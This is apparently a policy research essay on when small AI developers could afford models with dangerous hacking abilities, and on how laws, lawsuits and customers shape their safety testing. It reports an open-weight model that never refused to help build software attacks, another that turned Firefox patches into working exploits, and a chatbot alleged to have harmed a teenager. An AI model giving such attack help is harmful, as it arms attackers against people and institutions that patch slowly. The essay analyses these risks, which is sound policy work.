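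Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then gave the model an unpublished programming test, on which it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

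The gap between open-weight models and the frontier seems to have narrowed for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight models*).

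These averages can also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). But Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of those 35 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A strong result on these benchmarks does not show that China had caught up in hacking.

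None of these figures measures how far a typical small developer lags behind the frontier, because the companies with the best open-weight models are much richer than a typical small developer. Z.ai's yearly spending on research computing was more than ten times what Arcee spent on the whole Trinity family, and investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026. Z.ai was poor only compared with leaders such as Anthropic, which spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

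### What Arcee got for $20 million

Arcee is a better example of what a small developer can do. The company said, in a statement quoted by Interconnects, that $20 million covered computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. Three of these were Trinity Nano, Trinity Mini and Trinity Large, and the fourth was presumably AFM-4.5B, a small model that Arcee released in July 2025. VentureBeat, however, reported that Arcee committed the $20 million to a single 33-day training run for Trinity Large.

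The arithmetic supports Arcee's version. Its 2,048 chips running for 33 days come to 1.6 million chip-hours. At a guessed price of $4 per chip-hour, the run cost about $6.5 million. It would have cost $20 million only at a price of over $12. Nano and Mini trained for about 30 and 45 days on 512 older chips, which adds roughly $2.3 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Paying 30 people for six months, at $300,000 a year each, adds $4.5 million. That leaves just under $7 million of the $20 million for data, experiments and everything else. The final run for Trinity Large probably cost about a third of the $20 million usually given for the model.

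Reports also differ on what share of Arcee's money this was. VentureBeat's *Arcee aims to reboot U.S. open source AI with new Trinity models* said the company had raised $29.5 million, but VentureBeat put the total at just under $50 million when Trinity Large came out. Arcee's statement that it committed 65–70% of its capital fits the lower figure. The company may have raised more between the two reports.

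Arcee did not expect to match the frontier. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, told Interconnects that many of the team's targets came from the base version of GLM-4.5, an earlier Z.ai model. The first version of Trinity Large was weak for its time, but Arcee released a much better one, Trinity-Large-Thinking, in April 2026. VentureBeat relayed Arcee's comparison of the new version with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. Arcee's model scored 91.9 to Claude's 93.3 on PinchBench, which tests agents, and 52.3 to 53.1 on IFBench, which tests instruction following. The gap was wider on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, at 63.2 to 75.6.

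Arcee published those numbers itself, and the two government institutes focused on Chinese models when they looked for the strongest open-weight ones, so an independent comparison has to be indirect. VentureBeat's table shows gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scoring higher than Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking on science questions (80.1% to 76.3%) and competition mathematics (97.9% to 96.3%). Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 141, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Trinity-Large-Thinking is near that level, it was a year or more behind the frontier in general ability, though apparently much closer on some agent tasks. Two benchmarks are weak evidence, but a lag of about a year is plausible for a company with so little money.

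Arcee's later funding round would not have closed the gap. Even if the company had spent all $150 million on chips for one training run, at the same guessed price, it would have bought about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixteenth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

### Copying, borrowing and renting

A developer that is behind can skip many of the leader's experiments by reading published research, studying how the leading models behave, or learning that something is possible. If this saves a lot of money, companies that are behind should be able to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax did spend a larger share than OpenAI, but that Z.ai's share was about the same. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12%, close to OpenAI's 10%, if its training costs exclude video models. Three companies are too few to show whether the savings are real.

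Distillation is the most direct way to copy a model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a language model's ability with only 3% of the original's training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 3% doesn't include training the original, which the copier doesn't have to pay for.

Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude by extracting more than 13 million exchanges. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens, the price VentureBeat gives for Claude Opus 4.6, that many answers would have cost about $650,000, which a small developer could afford.

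It is less clear how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, though it can also see how they use its service. The testing company Andon Labs found that another Z.ai model, GLM-5, often called itself Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. Chinese developers have also published original methods that American companies use. For example, Arcee's Trinity models use only some of their parameters at a time, and Sirovatka and colleagues report that this part of the design follows DeepSeek's.

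Distillation has limits, especially for dangerous abilities. A model that refuses to write attack code gives a copier no examples of it to learn from. A developer can also close accounts that request suspiciously many answers, and outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer does not release. But a copier may not need examples of attacks, since much of the skill needed to find and exploit software flaws is ordinary programming skill.

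Starting from someone else's open-weight model, as Nous Research does, is cheaper still. Arcee also worked this way before it began training its own models, when 64 chips were enough for most of its needs. A developer that downloads the best open-weight model immediately gets capabilities only months behind the frontier, but it also gets the model's weaknesses. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

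This route works only as long as richer companies keep giving their models away. VentureBeat reported in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories had started moving towards closed products. The newest open-weight models are also expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times as many as Trinity Large, so a small company might be able to download it but not afford to serve it to many customers.

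Renting chips spares a developer the cost of buying them, but the training run is still large. Arcee rented its chips through a company called Prime Intellect and had to schedule the rest of its work around their availability. Atkins told VentureBeat that with the previous generation of chips, the run would have taken two to three months, by which time competitors would have moved on to new models. A chipmaker or cloud company might donate computing or exchange it for shares. That would help a cash-strapped developer more than almost anything else, but the supplier could then decide how large a model the developer can train.

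American policy may make renting computing power much harder for Chinese developers. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips without importing them. MiniMax rents all its research computing and Z.ai rents most of it, so both could be vulnerable if they rent abroad. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely.

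The rule could also slow small developers elsewhere, since many of them build on Chinese models. But if Chinese companies release fewer strong models, an American company like Arcee is more likely to be the first to release a downloadable model with a dangerous ability.

### How quickly an ability gets cheaper

Better methods and better data steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that training a model with a certain ability costs C₀ today, and that the cost falls by a factor of k every year. After t years, the cost is

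C(t) = C₀ / kᵗ

If C₀ is $500 million and k is 3, the cost after three years is $500 million / 27, or about $19 million.

The result depends heavily on k. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about 3 and 4, one of them from Amodei. More recent estimates are higher, partly because they are meant to include improvements to post-training. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

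*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, measures how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones, including by copying them. This rate is more relevant to a small developer. Its weighted average was 60× per year and its median 16×, and the paper's author expects about 20× for the coming year. Rohin Shah argued in a reply that the paper overestimates the rate, but agreed that 3× is too low.

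Two comparisons from the earlier table show why the estimates vary so much. Ten months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, GLM-4.7 slightly outscored it with 7.5 times less computation, which implies a k of about 11. But the updated DeepSeek-R1 had already matched it after three months with about eight times less computation, which, taken literally, implies a k of about 4,000. Methods can't have improved that much in three months. DeepSeek was probably already more efficient than Anthropic when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, or had learned from other companies' models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of this calculation could give a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold.

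The gains may also be smaller for developers with small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help large runs more than small ones. In one experiment, replacing an older type of network with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny run and 26 in a run 30 times larger. This matters more for a university or a hobbyist than for a company like Arcee, whose run was large enough to benefit from most such changes.

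The table applies the formula to a $500 million model. The last column shows how long the cost would take to fall to $6.5 million, the probable cost of Trinity Large's final run.

| k | Source | Cost after three years | Time until $6.5 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | $63 million | 6.3 years |
| 3 | Older estimates | $19 million | 4.0 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | $500,000 | 1.9 years |
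| 20 | MIRI's expected rate | $63,000 | 1.4 years |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | $4,000 | 1.1 years |

The lowest costs in the third column are not believable. A developer can save a great deal by distilling a stronger model, but it can't make the same saving again every year. The formula also leaves out the cost of staff and data, so it is more useful for one or two years than for three. It also treats computation and money as the same thing. Falling chip prices would make costs fall faster, but a small company that rents chips probably pays more for each operation than a laboratory that keeps its own chips busy all year.

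### When a small developer could have a 2026 hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI described its jump in cyber ability, and that of GPT-5.5 in the same month, as among the largest it had ever seen. CAISI tested both on ExploitBench, where a model gets a version of the Chrome browser's code with a known flaw and must build the most powerful attack it can. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

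The fastest way for a small developer to get this ability would be to download an open-weight model that has it. If open-weight models stay four to ten months behind in hacking, one should match Mythos Preview between August 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump, so matching it could take longer.

By autumn 2026, open-weight models could already do serious damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

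Training such a model from scratch would take longer. If Mythos Preview's final run cost $500 million and the cost of matching it falls tenfold each year (a k of 10), a $6.5 million run could match it in early 2028. With a k of 3, the date would be spring 2030, and Epoch AI's full range for k gives dates from mid-2027 to mid-2032. If the run cost $1 billion instead, the date with a k of 10 would be less than four months later. With a k of 10 and the $500 million figure, a developer that could spend $50 million on one run would match the model by about April 2027.

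Comparing computation instead of money gives a slightly later date. If Mythos Preview took as much computation as Grok 4, Anthropic used nearly 400 times as much as Arcee did for Trinity Large. With a k of 10, that gap would take about 2.6 years to close, until late 2028. The best guess is therefore 2028, though a year earlier or several years later would not be surprising.

This date applies only to hacking. AISI says its results do not apply to other abilities. A developer may find it harder to copy a model's ability to help with a biological weapon if the leading laboratories keep the most dangerous material out of their models.

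### Whether it would still matter by then

The best reason to think small developers will never matter is that another developer will reach the same capabilities first. If Moonshot or Z.ai releases a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview in early 2027, attackers will gain almost nothing when a company like Arcee trains a comparable one in 2028.

Many small developers also won't last that long. S&P Global's review of former front-runners showed that startups often stall, get bought or change their business. Those that keep training models may fall further behind, because Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. A developer that spends a hundredth as much as Anthropic today would spend a four-hundredth as much next year if its budget stayed the same.

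Falling further behind the frontier doesn't make a model less dangerous if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. Breaking into an old hospital computer takes the same skill in 2028 as in 2026. As training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to build models with that skill, and each will decide separately how carefully to test and release them. If each developer had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 5% with five developers and 39% with 50.

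The number of such companies could grow quickly. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030. That count leaves out models like Trinity Large, which took about 75 times less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous models could eventually need so little computation that developers could train them on small, unmonitored groups of chips.

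The argument that someone else will get there first also assumes that richer companies will keep releasing their best models openly. Chinese developers may stop if they lose access to chips, follow DeepSeek in adding a second approval before open release, or decide that closed products would earn more. In that case, a small American or European developer could be the first to make a dangerous ability available to everyone. It would also have a strong commercial reason to release its model, because the model would have few open-weight competitors.

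Open release adds another danger, because a model can become more capable after its developer releases it. Arcee AI raised Trinity Large's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 24% in the preview version to 96% with more post-training, without repeating the original training run. Anyone with enough chips and skill could have done something similar with the weights Arcee had published.

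Closed models can be stolen, and thieves who want a powerful one might find it easier to steal from a 30-person company than from Anthropic. The theft would matter only if nobody had already released an equally capable model. Small developers therefore matter most when richer companies have been more careful.

Much also depends on how defenders use the lag between closed and open models, which AISI describes as a chance to prepare. Two years is long enough to fix many software flaws. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because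 a criminal gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't.

The Firefox attacks support Papadatos's point. Mozilla, the browser's developer, had already fixed those flaws, but publishing the fixes showed attackers where to look before users were protected. Large technology companies can install updates within days, and by 2028 they will probably have little to fear from a model with 2026 abilities. But a hospital that depends on old equipment may still be running the same software.

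## How laws, lawsuits and customers act on small developers

A small developer that trains a dangerous model in 2028 may well fall outside the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three apply only to companies that train with an enormous amount of computation, and impose most of their duties only on those with high revenue. The European Union's AI Act has lower computing thresholds and no revenue test, so it covers many more small developers.

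### Who the laws cover

The three state laws share their main definitions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. It is a large frontier developer if its revenue, combined with that of any company that controls it, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

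The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will not require safety frameworks or audits until a year later, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

New York first planned to define large developers by their spending. According to an analysis on JD Supra, that version covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also counted some distilled models as frontier models if they cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators then adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Unlike the spending test, the revenue test doesn't cover a company that has spent its investors' money on a huge training run but sold almost nothing.

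The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidance treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video (SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025)). The developer must document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Commission presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it. The Commission can put a smaller model in this tier too (Article 51, at activeMind.legal). Open-source developers can avoid some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

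The table converts these thresholds into dollars, using the probable cost of Arcee's final run for Trinity Large ($6.5 million for 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations).

| Threshold | Operations | Cost at Arcee's rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ | $500,000 |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| California, New York and Illinois: frontier model | 10²⁶ | $500 million |

Of the seven models compared in the previous section, only Grok 4 clearly exceeds the states' threshold. GPT-5 seems to fall below it. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5 but was below even the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Arcee's Trinity Large was far below the EU threshold, so Arcee has only the EU's basic duties, and it may be exempt from some of those because it released the model's weights.

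### One developer under four laws

Suppose a developer had $20 million in revenue last year and used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model near the frontier. At Arcee's rate, the run would have cost about $600 million, so investors must have paid for nearly all of it. All three states would count it as a frontier developer, but not as a large one.

| | Duties that remain | Duties it escapes |
|---|---|---|
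| California | Publish a short transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; let safety staff report dangers | Safety framework; published risk assessments; regular reports on risks from internal use; fines |
| New York | The same report and ban on misleading claims; report incidents within 72 hours | The same as in California, plus registration and its fees |
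| Illinois | The same as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | The same as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU | All the duties for models with systemic risk; notify the Commission within two weeks | None on account of its size |

The remaining state duties are very light. The transparency report has to give the company's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Someone could write it in an afternoon. It doesn't have to mention a safety test, so a company could comply fully without having tested the model.

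The state laws also allow fines only against large developers for breaking these rules. California does let employees sue a small frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company that never hired safety staff may have no employees who qualify, although ordinary whistleblower law still applies.

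If the developer had reached the same ability with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the state laws would not have applied to it. They also would not apply to a company that only builds applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The same developer would have much more to do in Europe, and more to lose. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act as adopted in 2024 sets the maximum fine at whichever amount is higher. Three percent of this developer's turnover is only $600,000, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, most of a year's revenue.

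Enforcement of the EU AI Act has only just begun. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit that small will probably begin with the best-known companies.

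### Should small companies be exempt?

The usual argument for exemptions is that many compliance costs are fixed. If a framework, an audit and the required reports cost $2 million a year, they would take 10% of revenue at a company that earns $20 million and 0.02% at one that earns $10 billion. Expensive rules could leave the market to a few large companies. Small companies' models are also usually weaker. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

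But the legislators' reason applies only to companies behind the frontier, and their revenue test also exempts small companies at the frontier. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if its developer has few customers. The legislators partly conceded this in another finding, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require new laws.

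The fixed-cost argument is also weak for the companies that the revenue test helps. A developer that can't afford $2 million for compliance can hardly afford a $500 million training run, so the computing threshold already exempts it. The revenue test matters only to developers that have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of them may have spent it all on the run and be desperate to release the model, but developers in that position have the strongest incentive to skip safety tests. The argument applies better to the EU's lowest threshold, which a company can cross for about half a million dollars.

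California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department is supposed to keep the large category for "well-resourced" developers, which could justify counting money raised as well as revenue.

The computing threshold will also need revisiting. If the computation required for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched with 10²⁵ in 2027. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, recommends adjusting the EU's threshold over time and adding tests of ability. These changes would track the danger better than a fixed threshold, but if coverage depended on tests, a developer would not know for certain whether the law covered its model until it had trained and tested it.

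### What happened at Character.AI

A company that the AI safety laws don't cover can still be sued under ordinary law, as Character.AI was. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021 after leaving Google, which had refused to release a chatbot they developed there. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies were nervous about products that can say anything and that a startup could move faster. He said the idea was to "launch as fast as we can".

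The interview appears in the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company and both founders, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026). Kentucky alleges that they launched the chatbot in September 2022 without completing safety work they had endorsed in a research paper seven months earlier. The company showed no public sign of being short of money at the time, so if the allegation is true, ambition is a likelier reason for the haste than financial pressure.

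Commercial pressure was more visible by 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that before Google made its deal with the company that August, employees had worried about how the chatbots were affecting children. User growth slowed sharply late that summer. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, told staff in September that this was partly because students had gone back to school. Many of the users were evidently young, so strict protections for minors would have driven users away just when the company was struggling to gain them.

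*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the deal that brought both Character.AI founders back to Google was worth $2.7 billion. Families from several states sued Character.AI and Google, alleging negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and defective products. The first case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after sexualised conversations with a chatbot. The families' lawyers argued that Google was also responsible because the founders had developed the underlying technology while working there.

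Legal pressure changed Character.AI's product, but only three years after its launch. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company gave inquiries from regulators as one reason. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the change a good first step but asked how the company would check ages. Kentucky later alleged that children could still get in by entering a false date of birth.

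In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several of the families' cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. A federal judge in Florida had let most of the first case go ahead in May 2025, but that ruling meant only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true. The settlements therefore leave open whether the chatbots caused the deaths and injuries, and whether Google shared the blame.

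### Whether a richer partner will pay

Google's involvement probably helped the families, because Character.AI could not have paid much by itself. But the terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, Google paid. Google was also an unusually easy partner to sue, because it had employed the founders before and after they ran Character.AI, and they had worked on similar technology at Google. A fund that only bought shares would have been much harder to hold responsible.

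The $2.7 billion would have covered Character.AI's losses at the August 2026 rate for at least 25 years, but the company filed for bankruptcy after 26 months. Most of the money evidently went elsewhere, presumably to shareholders, and did not serve as a reserve for victims. Kentucky did not sue Google, so if the state wins, it may have to collect from a bankrupt company and its two founders.

A rich partner can make a developer more careful only if the partner is already involved, and expects to be liable, when the developer makes its decisions. In September 2022, nobody could have counted on Google to pay for Character.AI's mistakes. A deal two years later could compensate some victims, but it came too late to affect how the founders tested the first version.

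### Making someone pay for the harm

Several measures could change a small developer's decision before the release. In the earlier example, a judgment-proof company worth $200 million skipped a test that would have prevented $150 million of expected harm. It did so because testing would have cost it $31 million, mostly through the delay, and saved it only $3 million.

Required insurance would make the company bear more of the cost of that harm if insurers charged less for a tested model. With $1 billion of cover, testing would reduce a fair premium by $15 million and save the company $18 million in total, still less than the $31 million cost of testing. The savings would match that cost at about $1.9 billion of cover. The premium for an untested model would then be at least $28 million, and a company that could afford neither the premium nor the delay would not release the model at all.

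None of the four laws requires such insurance, and it would be hard to price. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes, and one open-weight model could lead to thousands of claims at once. If they charged every developer the same, insurance would give a developer no reason to test. It could even make the developer less careful, because the insurer would pay for an accident.

By the same arithmetic, making investors or partners liable would lead to the test only if they had about $1.9 billion at stake between them and enough influence over the company to insist on it. At present, shareholders normally risk only what they invested. A partner that helped build the product is easier to sue, as Google found.

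The new state laws add little to this. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream harm. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits over violations of their acts, although victims can still sue under other laws. The state laws count a controlling company's revenue as part of the developer's, so a small frontier developer would be classed as large if Google bought it. A deal to hire its founders and license its technology would not change its classification unless it also gave Google control.

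Broader liability could also backfire. A partner might avoid asking about safety for fear that a court would treat its involvement as grounds for liability. Cautious investors might stop funding small developers, which would leave those companies with less money and less careful owners.

### Paying for the wait

Free testing would barely affect the decision in the example, because it would save the company only $1 million of the $31 million. To change the decision, the testers would also have to work fast enough that the delay reduced the company's chance of survival by less than 1.5 percentage points, instead of 15.

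A grant to cover the company's running costs during the tests would do much more. In the earlier runway example, the company's survival depended on how many months of cash it had left after the release. If a grant covered its bills for the two months of testing, it would have as many months left as if it had released the model immediately. For a company that burns $1.5 million a month, the grant would be $3 million, far less than the $150 million of expected harm it would prevent. The grant would work less well if a competitor could overtake the model during those two months. Companies might also exaggerate how short of cash they are, or threaten to skip tests they would have run anyway.

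None of the four laws offers such a grant, and government testers probably have little time for small developers. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if California's legislature funds the work. The cluster could give small developers cheap computing for tests, but its stated aims are research and wider access to computing, so it might just as easily help more companies train models.

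### Refusing to supply or buy

A cloud provider could refuse to rent chips for a large training run unless the developer agreed to have the model tested, or refuse to host the finished model without seeing the results. If every provider did this, even a desperate company would run the tests, because skipping them would no longer be the quick way to release a model. The four laws don't require providers to check their customers' tests, but the American licensing rule for Chinese companies' use of chips abroad shows that a government can use data centres as a checkpoint.

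Acting on their own, cloud providers have little reason to make customers meet safety conditions, because they lose rent whenever they turn a customer away, and the customer can go to a less strict competitor. Some also sell their own models or own shares in leading laboratories, so a small developer could reasonably suspect them of using safety as an excuse to hold it back. For open-weight models, the conditions have to apply before or during training, because refusing to host a model achieves very little once people have downloaded the weights.

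Customers may be the most practical source of pressure on a company that is short of money, since it needs their contracts to survive. In the example, a test report would have to raise the company's chance of survival by 14 percentage points to make up for the delay, which one big contract could do. Some buyers are already starting to ask for this kind of evidence. In *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects companies not covered by New York's law to feel its effects when customers vet their suppliers. The EU's rules also entitle businesses that build on a model to information about it, which helps them ask good questions.

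A purchasing rule works best if it names the tests and requires the results, because a general safety questionnaire is easy to fill in. Most buyers care mainly about harm to themselves. Governments have more reason to ask about harm to the public, and could refuse to buy any model without a dangerous-capability evaluation. But American agencies kept adopting Grok during its image scandal, so they can't be relied on to refuse. Purchasing rules also don't affect people who download a model for free, or customers who choose a supplier because its models refuse fewer requests.
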